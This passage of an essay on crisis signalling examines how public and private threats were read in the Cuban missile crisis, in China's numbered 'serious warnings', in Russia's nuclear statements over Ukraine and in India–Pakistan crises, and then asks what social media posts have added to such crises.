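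Kennedy thought he could not simply ignore Khrushchev's second offer because it was public. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky later said it had not occurred to anyone in Moscow that publicizing the Turkish demand would make things harder for the White House. In Kurizaki's theory of private threats, publicity similarly makes it harder for the other side to give way.

That same day a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers took this as a deliberate escalation, but the local commanders had fired without Moscow's approval. Katagiri and Min found that actions shaped beliefs more than words did in the Berlin crisis. In Cuba, however, the shootdown was misleading, and the private letter was a better guide to what Khrushchev wanted.

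### The private deal and the price of an alert

Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret, and that the United States needed an answer the next day. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

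Khrushchev seems to have been ready to settle before Dobrynin's report reached him, so the promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey may have mattered less than its secrecy suggests. Historians took a long time to weigh the promise. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis came out after his death, and its editor, Theodore Sorensen, did not admit until 1989 that he had removed the explicit account of the deal.

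Framel's thesis on the Cuban Missile Crisis, *Assessing Credibility* (2023), finds that private signals were sometimes meaningful and differed little from public ones. That seems right for most of the thirteen days, but the private US promise to remove its missiles from Turkey was a large exception.

The United States also sent an expensive signal. On October 24 Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, went to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for war, and kept some of the bombers in the air around the clock. McNamara wanted to stand the force down as soon as possible to save spare parts, but in the record Sawada and colleagues quote, he advised against doing so that day because Moscow would notice.

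An alert is expensive to run and awkward to stop. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, the head of US Strategic Air Command, added his own signal to the alert by addressing his crews over an uncoded radio channel, apparently without asking the White House. The Soviets could listen in but could not tell whether the president had approved the broadcast.

### Why the two governments built a hotline

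During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962, took nearly twelve hours to get from the US embassy in Moscow to Washington. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his embassy sent its urgent coded cables through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. By October 28 Khrushchev was in such a hurry that he had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read out on the radio. Broadcasting was faster than sending messages through the embassies, but the whole world heard each offer at the same time as Kennedy.

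In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, a teletype link rather than a telephone, which opened on August 30. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators an exact text to work from and leaders time to think before they replied. The hotline delivered messages faster while preserving most of the care that went into writing them.

The hotline also settled most questions about who had sent a message, though the message could still be a bluff. It was useful for reassurance. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the ship to investigate. The message cost nothing to send, but the Soviets had reason to believe it, because neither side wanted a misread radar screen to start a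 clash.

### Whether public threats bound leaders

Historical cases also bear on whether a public threat makes it harder for a leader to back down. Snyder and Borghard looked for evidence of this in crises after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They found no case of the most convincing kind, in which the public opposed military action, the leader threatened it anyway, and voters then punished the leader for backing down.

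"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examines crises since 1945 and finds little evidence of audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders are thought to face for backing down from public threats. It gives four reasons. Leaders usually keep their threats vague, because a clear commitment might force them into a war they don't want. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Voters who care about national honor want their leader to stand firm whether or not the leader has promised to. Authoritarian rivals don't seem to reason about audience costs as the theory requires.

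Much of the disagreement among scholars about audience costs is over whether the public punishes a leader for inconsistency or for failing to defend the country's honor. The day after announcing the blockade, Kennedy agreed with his brother that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. This is weak evidence of an audience cost, because 70 percent of Americans had wanted a harder line on Cuba before he made any threat. A president who had never mentioned the missiles would have faced much the same anger.

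In 1959, during India's border dispute with China, Prime Minister Nehru published his government's uncompromising letters to Beijing. He reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave up the disputed land. Snyder and Borghard argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win. Nehru also wanted a hard line, so publishing the letters locked him into a position he had already chosen.

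Sometimes voters would have punished a leader for carrying out a threat. In 1994 President Clinton threatened to invade Haiti, though only 31 percent of Americans supported the intervention. Haiti's rulers gave in, with American forces ready to land.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in a 2012 study of great-power crises. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, lists Trachtenberg's three claims: leaders avoid threats that would bind them, rivals ignore such threats when leaders do make them, and other factors explain the outcomes of crises better. Slantchev agrees that other factors were often more important, but he thinks the first two claims are inconsistent. Leaders have no reason to avoid a public threat unless backing down from it would hurt them, and if it would, a rival would be foolish to ignore the threat.

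Slantchev also finds evidence for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, deliberately roused nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted a settlement that Germans found humiliating. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other on the upper Nile, Lord Salisbury could not make even minor concessions once he had gone public. Snyder and Borghard reply that the British were furious with France before Salisbury published anything. Slantchev also points out that Trachtenberg treats a Russian ambassador's lack of concern about British opinion in 1878 as evidence but dismisses Gromyko's concern about American opinion in 1962.

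Slantchev's objection is weaker than it looks, because leaders can have good reason to avoid binding threats even if rivals ignore them. A leader can face a real penalty at home even if the rival doesn't notice it. Khrushchev, for example, underestimated the trouble that Gromyko described to him. A leader in Kennedy's position is then bound by a commitment that makes retreat painful, while the rival hasn't understood it. Similarly, in the earlier bluffing example, raising the penalty for backing down had no effect on the risk of war unless Arden knew about it.

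In the experiment described earlier, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026, *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*) found that Americans expected a foreign public to disapprove of its leader's empty threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Takei and colleagues suggest that historians may miss audience costs because a state facing a rival with high audience costs tends to give way before a crisis starts. Their participants, though, were asked directly about a foreign public's opinion, while Khrushchev had to think of the question himself.

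Snyder and Borghard accept that some threats succeed too early to leave a trace, but they argue that this argument is taken too far, because a leader who runs no risk of punishment can't gain leverage from that risk. They also doubt that real voters notice a broken threat as easily as survey participants, who have just read about it.

A 2018 statistical study, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimates audience costs separately for each country, so it doesn't rely on famous crises. It finds that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects its threats to work. Higher costs would still make the world more peaceful, because they also discourage other countries from challenging the country that has them. A free press is one factor that raises these costs, which gives some support to Morse and Pratt's worry about a fragmenting press. The estimates depend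 on a model in which audience costs exist and rivals understand them, so they can't show whether Khrushchev understood them.

On balance, the case studies are stronger evidence of how leaders behave than of whether audience costs exist. Leaders kept their threats vague, and fear of being caught bluffing rarely decided how a crisis ended. That supports the skeptics' view that audience costs were usually low even before social media.

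### When statements of resolve work

Public statements may still matter for other reasons. McManus (2017), in *Statements of Resolve*, coded American presidents' statements that the country would not back down and found that they influenced the outcome of conflicts only when the president was able to follow through. This ability depends on military strength and domestic politics, including the president's popularity and the hawkishness of people who could block a war. Drawing on case studies of the Cuban missile crisis, the Vietnam War and Reagan's dealings with the Soviet Union, she argues that adversaries paid attention to these conditions.

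This fits better with Snyder and Borghard than it might seem, because they accept that rivals look at whether a country is united behind a policy and strong enough to carry it out, though they deny that rivals expect voters to punish a broken promise.

In the fishing dispute, Arden lands whenever it thinks the chance of a fight is below 50 percent. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Belmar's parliament and navy would allow a war. No statement about the president's own determination, however often it is repeated, can raise the chance of a fight above 40 percent, so Arden lands. If parliament and the navy are instead 80 percent likely to allow a war, independently of the president's determination, a statement that makes Arden 70 percent sure of that determination raises the chance of a fight to 56 percent, and Arden stays home.

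McManus's result therefore lets a foreign ministry filter posts with little effort, starting with the threats that the sender has the ships, money and votes to carry out. The filter works less well for a leader who can act without anyone's approval, because more of that leader's threats pass it.

### Why ships persuade

The squadron in the earlier models persuaded Arden because only a resolved Belmar would pay for it. Post and Sechser doubt that real mobilizations work this way in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*. Using new data on coercive threats in international crises, they find that mobilizing forces makes a demand more likely to succeed. They conclude that this is probably because the forces change the local military balance, not because mobilizing makes it politically harder for the leader to retreat.

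A change in the military balance can deter without revealing resolve. An unresolved Belmar that values the bank at 30 expects to lose 5 in a war it has an even chance of winning. If ships raise its chance to 80 percent, it expects to gain 4 and will fight. If the ships cost only 20, both kinds of Belmar would send them, so Arden would learn nothing about Belmar's resolve. Arden would still stay home, because it would face a war with either kind.

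This changes how to read Katagiri and Min's result that actions outweigh words. The White House may have paid more attention to Soviet actions because they were costly and therefore sincere, or because a closed border changed the situation it had to deal with, whatever Khrushchev intended. A message can't change the situation in that way, however much effort goes into it.

Sending ships makes a state stronger as well as conveying its resolve, which also makes it riskier to turn to military moves when a rival ignores its posts. The rival has a reason to send ships of its own even if it understands the signal perfectly, whereas it could relax or give way if the ships only conveyed resolve.

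Sending warships doesn't always work either. During the hostage crisis that began in Tehran in 1979, President Carter sent the carrier *Kitty Hawk* toward the Persian Gulf and warned Iran, partly in private, not to harm the American hostages or put them on trial. Iran's leaders toned down their rhetoric and held no trials, but Carter's public threats failed to get the hostages released. Snyder and Borghard conclude that what the United States demanded mattered more than whether it made the threat in public.

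Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied the first three moves in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They found that a challenger who starts without violence is less likely to set off an escalation if it is visibly strong and resolved. When the stakes are low, states tend to answer violence with violence and restraint with restraint, so striking first to make the other side back off is unlikely to work. Their data separate moves only into violent and non-violent, so a private warning and a televised ultimatum fall in the same category.

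### Crises with fewer messages

A more basic problem with several older crisis datasets, which Snyder and Borghard take from work by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, is that many of the cases involve no threat of the relevant kind. Even the better sources come from a period when leaders made public threats sparingly, unlike a president who posts every day about everything. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that American presidents often kept crises out of the public eye, especially when the strategic stakes were modest, even though a public threat might have given them credibility.

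Katagiri and Min's collection of 18,000 documents from a superpower confrontation averages roughly 300 a month, if it covers about five years. Trump published 861 posts in May 2026, almost three times as many. The comparison is rough, because a cable is much longer than a post and few of those posts concerned a crisis. The White House found public statements noisier than private ones even at the older rate.

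The archives can't show whether officials would have kept taking Khrushchev's deadlines seriously if he had set a new one every week, because he set only two in three years. The deadlines that Trump posted during the Iran war of 2026 are a closer test.

Records of past crises cannot show whether private messages would stay informative once language models can draft them as effortlessly as public posts. But the American promise in 1962 to remove missiles from Turkey did not depend on drafting. Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that set out the deal, and Kennedy handed it back.

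## Warnings issued in bulk: China, Russia, India and Pakistan

Some governments have issued warnings more often than Khrushchev, who set two deadlines in three years. China sent the United States 497 numbered warnings between 1958 and 1971. Russian officials have talked about nuclear war since the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan have gone through six militarized crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. If too many warnings make sincere ones hard to notice, these governments' rivals should have started ignoring their warnings, and some should have suffered as a result.

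### The warning over Korea

In the early hours of October 3, 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so India passed the message on. American troops crossed within days, and Chinese troops secretly entered Korea later that month.

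Sartori explains Washington's disbelief with her theory of reputations for honesty. That summer China had vowed to take Taiwan even though President Truman had sent the US Seventh Fleet to protect it, but it did not try. In her account, China lost its credibility over Korea because it had bluffed over Taiwan. This explanation doesn't depend on how many warnings China issued, since a single recent bluff could have the same effect.

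American officials also had other reasons to doubt the warning. Truman thought Panikkar took Beijing's side, and officials reasoned that if China had meant to fight, it would have stepped in over the summer, when North Korea was winning. At the start of November, Chinese troops badly beat an American cavalry regiment at Unsan, but General MacArthur still launched an offensive toward the Chinese border on November 24. He underestimated how many Chinese soldiers had crossed the border, because they marched at night and hid by day. Since a lost battle didn't change his mind, a better Chinese record over Taiwan might not have either.

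### Nearly five hundred "serious warnings"

China's Foreign Ministry issued its first numbered "serious warning" to the United States on September 7, 1958, when American warships were helping Taiwan supply islands that China was shelling. *China's Final Warning*, a dated list that the Wiktionary contributor Geographyinitiative compiled mostly from newspapers, shows only about 350 warnings by the end of 1964, though popular accounts sometimes say the total had passed 900 by that year. The last warning on the list, the 497th, came on December 24, 1971. The list is an amateur's working notes, and one entry is plainly out of sequence, but reports from the time support it. *China Claims Violations*, a May 1969 report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, mentioned the 468th warning, which matches the list's count at that time.

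That is an average of 37 a year, but the warnings were unevenly spread. China issued 31 in a little over five weeks during the 1958 shelling and only six between January and early November 1969.

China's warnings followed a formula. The 425th, in February 1967, concerned an incident that, according to Beijing, killed one Chinese fisherman and wounded three. The 482nd, in February 1971, concerned an American military plane that had spent three minutes over one of the Paracel Islands in the South China Sea. Both were called a "serious warning," so Washington could not tell from the wording which incident China minded more.

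The Americans certainly came to ignore the warnings, if they had ever heeded them. Their ships and planes kept returning to the same islands, and Russian speakers still call an empty threat "the last Chinese warning." But no war followed, and the warnings had not threatened one. China had declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles three days before the first warning, and a state that never objects to intrusions risks appearing to accept them. The warnings failed as threats, but Beijing may not have meant them that way, and repetition may have strengthened them as legal protests.

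A private complaint finally led the United States to keep its ships farther from the Paracels. On March 24, 1972, a month after President Nixon's visit to Beijing, China's UN ambassador, Huang Hua, told American officials in New York that a US warship and an aircraft had entered Chinese waters and airspace near the islands. He said China had always warned about this in public but was raising it privately because the visit had been so recent. On April 3 Washington replied that it had told its forces to stay at least 12 nautical miles from the islands, without conceding China's claim.

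One private message seems to have achieved what 497 public warnings had not. The change of channel was not the only reason, because by then the two governments wanted something from each other. Washington had little reason to respect the line in 1965 and a strong one in 1972. A 498th public warning might also have worked, although Washington would have found it harder to comply without seeming to back down.

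### A vocabulary that kept its meaning

In the year before its war with India in October 1962, China sent the United States some forty numbered warnings that had no consequences. Over the same period it sent India increasingly sharp protests, and then attacked.

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, explain how a careful reader could have told the two apart. Chinese statements carry different weight depending on who issues them. The lowest level is an answer at a Foreign Ministry press briefing, followed by a statement by the ministry's spokesman, a statement in the ministry's own name, and finally a statement by the government of the People's Republic. The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has its own scale, on which an editorial outranks an article signed "commentator." Most of what the newspaper prints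 is not written on behalf of the party leadership.

The numbered warnings came from a ministry spokesman, near the bottom of the official hierarchy. Godwin and Miller say that at the lowest levels Beijing may only be putting its position on record.

The wording also follows a scale. Telling a rival it is "playing with fire" is a mild warning. In stronger warnings, China tells the rival that Chinese restraint is not weakness, then that China's "forbearance has limits," then that the rival will meet "the punishment it deserves." Both scales rose together in the lead-up to China's attack on Vietnam in February 1979.

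| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| July 26 and 29, 1978 | Regional officials | Protests over border incidents |
| August and September | A vice foreign minister | Protests at talks in Hanoi |
| November 7 | Foreign Ministry | China had shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance" |
| November 10 | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam was "not to turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" |
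| December 13 | Foreign Ministry | "there is a limit to China's forbearance and restraint" |
| December 25 | *People's Daily* editorial | "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning" |
| February 17, 1979 | Chinese government | China was "forced to counterattack" |

Godwin and Miller interpret the November editorial as a sign that Beijing was ready to use force and the December one as a sign that it had decided to. The attack came 54 days after the December editorial. These warnings were easy to write, and a newspaper could have printed the strongest in July. They carried information because China did not use the strong phrases for minor grievances.

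The earlier example of a flood of threats suggests why this works. Suppose an unresolved Belmar complains in posts and sends a formal note in only 30 percent of its crises. Arden can then ignore the posts and read the notes. A note raises its estimate of the chance of a fight to 43 percent instead of 22, however many posts there are. The volume does harm only when complaints and serious warnings arrive in the same form, as when a president mocks comedians and threatens war from one account and foreign ministries have to sort the messages themselves.

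American governments have had a similar scale. Godwin and Miller describe official language moving from "no option has been taken off the table" to "all options are on the table" and finally to saying there is no option except force.

But a clear vocabulary doesn't make a rival give way. Godwin and Miller count four times outside the Taiwan dispute when China openly deployed major forces to deter a rival, and three of them ended in war. Vietnam began its full-scale invasion of Cambodia, one of the things China most wanted to prevent, on the day of the December editorial. Vietnam had signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union the month before and may have understood Beijing's warnings well.

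The phrases are also easier to interpret in hindsight than at the time. In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described Taiwan's relationship with China as a special one between states. Over the next two months, Chinese warnings escalated further than in any other crisis since the Cold War. *People's Daily* revived an authoritative byline, "Observer," which it had not used since the 1960s, and a communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported an order to mobilize. The warnings stopped almost overnight in mid-September, after President Clinton had assured China that his policy on Taiwan was unchanged and Taiwan's bid for a seat at the United Nations had failed. An analyst who applied the lesson of 1979 in early September would have wrongly predicted an attack.

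Godwin and Miller discuss nine major disputes in which China used this system, from Korea to Taiwan in 2003–04. China used force against its rival in four: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. The other five were the American war in Vietnam and four confrontations over Taiwan, one involving missile tests near the island. Four in nine is a rough figure from hand-picked cases, and the warnings in the other five may have been sincere threats that worked, but it is still a much better reason to pay attention than none in 497.

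### Russia's nuclear statements

Russia's warnings during its war on Ukraine have followed no such orderly scale. When President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on February 24, 2022, he threatened anyone who interfered with consequences they had never faced in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. On September 21, while his army was retreating, he said that Russia would defend its territory with every means available and that he was not bluffing. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and current deputy chairman of the Security Council, has written about nuclear war on social media so often that few governments respond to any single post.

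The argument that these threats lost their effect is based on what the West did next. It sent Ukraine longer-range rocket launchers in 2022, promised modern tanks in January 2023, delivered F-16 fighters in 2024 and, later that year, let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Russian officials had warned against each step, but Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Ukraine heeded the threats even less and sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), Sood, a former Indian diplomat, attributes this to Ukraine's belief that its existence was in danger.

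Others argue that Russia's warnings restrained the West. No NATO government sent combat troops or tried to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and some weapons came late. In July 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States was withholding long-range missiles partly to avoid a third world war. Ukraine received the first of them more than a year later.

These two arguments concern different decisions, and both may be right. The limit on direct involvement seems firm, but the statements probably didn't create it. President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine in December 2021, before Putin's main threats, and Sood notes that Ukraine's backers had several reasons to stay out. Russia's thousands of warheads would have been one of those reasons even without Medvedev's posts. The statements are more likely to have affected the speed of weapons deliveries,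 but problems with stocks, training and money slowed those deliveries too.

A tally of Russian threats couldn't settle the matter, because it would count Putin's speech of September 2022 and a Medvedev post equally, while American officials treated them very differently. In October 2022 Biden said publicly that the risk of nuclear Armageddon was the highest since 1962, and in November the CIA's director met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of nuclear use. By then Russia was losing ground that it had just claimed to annex, which made its threat more plausible. After months of Russian threats, American officials were still paying attention to them and judging them by the military situation.

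Russia's record of dropping threats is also imperfect evidence that its threats are empty. Each weapons delivery was a new and more provocative step, so Russia's restraint over rocket launchers is little guide to what it would do if its nuclear forces came under serious attack.

Russia may have turned to riskier signals because its verbal warnings were ignored. In November 2024, days after reports that Washington had permitted the missile strikes on Russian territory, Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine with looser conditions for use. Two days later Russia fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with conventional ones. The launch was publicly alarming, but Russia had notified the United States about half an hour earlier, which assured Washington that this was not the start of a nuclear attack. The deliveries and the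 strikes into Russia continued. The case fits the theory that noise drives states to riskier signals, but it doesn't prove it, because Russia may have wanted to test the weapon anyway.

### Two submarines that nobody could see

In July 2025 President Trump gave Russia a deadline to make progress on ending the war in Ukraine, then brought it forward to August 8. Medvedev mocked his ultimatums on X, and after Trump told him to watch his words, he alluded to "Dead Hand," a Soviet system built to launch nuclear missiles automatically if the country's leaders were killed. On August 1 Trump posted that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions." He added that words "can often lead to unintended consequences."

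Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin did not respond until August 4. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that American submarines were always on duty, that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric, and that Putin's position was the one that counted, in effect telling Washington to ignore Medvedev.

Analysts disagreed about whether Trump's announcement did any good. Heather Williams of CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls it largely performative in her commentary *What Trump's Submarine Threat and Russia's INF Exit Really Mean*. The United States has 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, with four or five on patrol at a time. They are designed to avoid detection, so nobody outside the American navy could confirm that any had moved. Williams thinks Trump may have been addressing mainly Americans who wanted him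 to look strong, though he may also have wanted to press Russia over Ukraine.

Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, takes the post more seriously. He concludes that the national security team helped write it, because the post gave Medvedev's title correctly while Trump did not seem to know it in an interview soon afterward, and because Trump later explained the decision by saying what "we" had thought. He expects the order made some submarines readier to fire. He also argues that bombers, which Russia can see, would have been too strong a response, and that the message showed Russia that the US could respond to its nuclear threats.

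Lavikainen's evidence about the drafting is good, but it shows only that the post was a considered statement of policy, and governments can also draft a bluff with care. An administration with no intention of confronting Russia could have published the same words without suffering any consequence that Russia could observe.

His point about low risk also counts against him. In Trager's model, a costless threat informs a rival only if sending it is somewhat dangerous. If the submarine announcement could hardly provoke Russia, Moscow could learn little from it about how far Trump would go. Peskov's calm reply fits both readings, since Lavikainen thinks Russia had no reason to react to a minor change in readiness and Williams thinks there was nothing Russia could check.

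Later events slightly favor Williams. On August 4 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the limits of the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement that banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Medvedev posted that opponents should "expect further steps." Russia had been moving toward that decision for years, so Trump's post did not cause it, but the post did not silence Medvedev. On August 15 Trump met Putin in Alaska. Lavikainen's larger claim, that such replies shape what Russia expects in a later crisis, has not been tested.

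### What India and Pakistan ignored

Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, find that nuclear threats between India and Pakistan have become rarer with each crisis. The two countries would seem the most likely pair to be drawn into conflict by noisy threats, because they are nuclear-armed neighbors with a territorial dispute and hostile television coverage. Yusuf and Zeb describe much of what observers call Pakistan's nuclear signaling, including tests of nuclear-capable missiles, as "noise" meant to put India and outside powers on notice.

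Yusuf and Zeb note that neither India nor Pakistan has kept its nuclear weapons ready to fire, so either would have to take several preparatory steps before using one. They know of no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any of the five crises they study, from 2001 to 2025. A rival watching for those steps could therefore worry less about the speeches.

Moeed Yusuf is not a neutral judge. He was Pakistan's national security adviser under Imran Khan, whose conduct in 2019 the paper praises, and the paper tends to present Pakistan as the more restrained side. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, blames Pakistan for using its nuclear weapons as a shield for attacks on India. But he also writes of "rhetorical noise" and thinks leaders on both sides have been more restrained in their nuclear rhetoric than outsiders recognize. Because the two writers disagree about nearly everything else,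 their agreement here is stronger evidence than either account alone.

After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India sent some 800,000 troops to the border and Pakistan sent its own. The two governments barely spoke to each other, and both directed much of their talk of war at the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. American diplomats then pressed Pakistan to act against militants and India to hold back.

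In late May 2002 Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. India's Foreign Ministry said it was not particularly impressed by "missile antics" aimed at Pakistani voters. The two countries notified each other before such tests, which reassured the other side's army even though the tests alarmed the public.

India could dismiss Pakistan's warnings because it already took the risk of nuclear war seriously. Brajesh Mishra, its national security adviser at the time, later said that India was fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border. Sood remarks that Pakistan's leaders did not need to state the danger, because it was inherent in the situation.

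India's mobilization was a costly signal. Sood estimates that it cost about $1.5 billion and led to 798 casualties. India got some of what it wanted, including a Pakistani ban on several militant groups, but its planners found mobilization too slow to repeat and wanted a faster option. India's responses changed in later crises.

| Crisis | Nuclear threats or hints from Pakistan | India's use of force |
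|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Several, and missile tests | Mobilized, did not attack |
| 2008 | None | None |
| 2016 | None of note | Claimed raids across the line dividing Kashmir |
| 2019 | One pointed hint | Air strike on Pakistan itself |
| 2025 | Few | Missiles and drones against targets deep inside Pakistan |

The table shows that India used more force as Pakistan's nuclear talk declined, which may mean that Pakistan's threats had lost their effect. Prime Minister Modi said after the 2025 fighting that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail," which suggests that his government had decided to disregard such threats. But the 2008 crisis does not fit this explanation well, because Pakistan made no nuclear threat then and India, under a different prime minister, did not attack.

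Yusuf and Zeb attribute the change mostly to Indian politics and American tolerance, neither of which depends on how many warnings anyone issued. Modi publicized the 2016 raids, which made it harder for him to do less after the next attack. In 2019 he was campaigning for reelection, and the United States hinted that it understood India's wish to retaliate.

Pakistan denied that the 2016 raids had happened and took foreign diplomats to the supposed site to prove it. Because it acknowledged no attack, the government faced no pressure to retaliate, and the confrontation faded. If India's claim was true, Pakistan's false denial did more for peace than an honest statement would have. Yusuf and Zeb think the denial also had a drawback, since the lack of retaliation may have led India to expect none the next time.

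Their account of 2019 similarly warns that reassurance, like threats, may lead to an attack. Between the bombing that killed more than forty Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama on February 14 and India's air strike near Balakot on February 26, Pakistan publicly tried to lower tensions. They suspect that India took this to mean Pakistan would not respond to a strike. They cite no Indian official who reasoned this way, and India had other motives, including its election and public anger.

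### Threats that never reached Twitter

India made the most dangerous threat of the 2019 crisis in private. After Pakistan answered India's air strike with one of its own on February 27 and captured an Indian pilot, India told Pakistan, directly and through other governments, that it was preparing to fire missiles. Ajay Bisaria, India's ambassador in Islamabad, later said that Pakistan knew of nine missiles and returned the pilot because it took the threat seriously. Pakistani officials say their government released him as a gesture, having made its point and wanting to stop. The threat and the release came so close together that neither account is easy to refute.

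India publicly denied deploying the missiles. Both prime ministers largely kept explicit threats off their own Twitter accounts. Others were less restrained. The National Interest's *Dangerous Political Agendas in India and Pakistan are Being Promoted Via Twitter* reports that Pakistan's military spokesman posted a series of tweets and pictures within hours of India's air strike. Khan urged India in a video message to join Pakistan in de-escalating.

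Khan also tried to telephone Modi. India refused the call and told him to send any urgent message through Bisaria. Pakistan had escalated the crisis that day by convening the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and its military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means." This was the closest anyone in Pakistan came to a nuclear threat, and Yusuf and Zeb regard it as a general show of resolve.

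Private channels between India and Pakistan have also been unreliable. During the 1999 conflict at Kargil in Kashmir, the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, assured his Indian counterpart by telephone that his army had nothing to do with the intruders on the Indian side. India had intercepted calls between Pakistani generals showing that it was involved. In 2008, while the attack on Mumbai was still under way, Pakistan's president took a call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister and threatened war. The caller was a militant in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military prepared for an attack before the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, established that the call was a hoax.

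In 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, India said it would hit back, and Pakistan promised a response of "quid pro quo plus." Both followed through. India fired missiles at targets in Kashmir and Punjab on the night of May 6. Pakistan shot down Indian jets and, on May 10, struck back across India. The United States at first left the two countries to sort it out, but then pressed both into a ceasefire.

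Yusuf and Zeb slightly understate the nuclear signaling when they say there was none of note. In late April Pakistan's railways minister, Hanif Abbasi, publicly boasted that the country's missiles and 130 warheads were meant for India. India attacked after this boast, and Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif later called a meeting of the National Command Authority, then canceled it. He called it while American diplomacy was at its height, so this more serious gesture may have helped to draw Washington in. There was plenty of noise that May, including fabricated pictures and video, but the leaders' own warnings were accurate. Those warnings were believed but did not prevent fighting, because each side had decided it would rather fight than appear to give way.

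### What posts have added

The main studies of social media in crises have found modest effects. Freedman and Williams's book of case studies covers India and Pakistan in 2019, the United States and Iran in 2020, China during the pandemic, and Russia and Ukraine from 2013 to 2023. They find that online campaigns mostly reinforce what people at home already believe, work poorly on foreign audiences and are hard for governments to control. They write that "a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis"; stakes, military options and economic risks still decide how crises develop.

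One of their own examples is nearly an exception. In August 2018 Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, tweeted her alarm at the arrest of a Saudi activist. Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador, threatened to freeze new trade and recalled its students. No one threatened force, but a message aimed at Canadians set off a serious quarrel with a foreign government. On social media a government can't choose its audience as it can with a diplomatic note.

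Freedman and Williams think the most dangerous moment in Trump's exchanges with North Korea involved a tweet he never sent. He sent 26,236 tweets as president in his first term, and he taunted Kim Jong Un about the size of his nuclear button. He then planned to announce that the families of American troops would leave South Korea, but aides talked him out of it. Kim would probably have seen the announcement as preparation for an attack. Kennedy's evacuation of families from Guantanamo in 1962 sent a similar signal. The unsent tweet was more dangerous than the insults because it reported something a state would do before a war, whereas anyone could have written the insults.

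Williams and Drew (2020), in *Escalation by Tweet*, argue that officials' tweets pose a dilemma for the United States. The tweets can help foreign governments understand American thinking, or they can confuse those governments in a crisis and give them a reason to escalate. Williams and Drew describe escalation as a web in which a crisis can spread along many paths, instead of a ladder that states climb one step at a time. *Twitter Escalation*, the King's College London project page for their research, advises leaders to stop tweeting during crises and rely on coordinated messages.

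The advice is sensible for threats, but it goes further than the evidence. The study covers crises from 2018 to 2020, none of which became a major war, and the project's simulations used small groups of students. A blanket rule would also have prevented Khan's video. Keeping improvised messages out of the channel that carries the serious ones, as China did with its numbered warnings, would help more.

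Forged messages are a separate danger. In 2008 a hoax telephone call was enough to make Pakistan's military prepare for war. After hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others in July 2020 to run a bitcoin fraud, Williams (2020), in *Last week's Twitter hack could have been much, much worse*, imagined a tweet from a hijacked account of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Eight months later that account posted a meaningless string of letters and punctuation because the small child of the employee who managed it had got hold of the keyboard. People joked about launch codes, and no government is known to have changed its alert level.

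## Threats and deadlines by post in the Iran war of 2026
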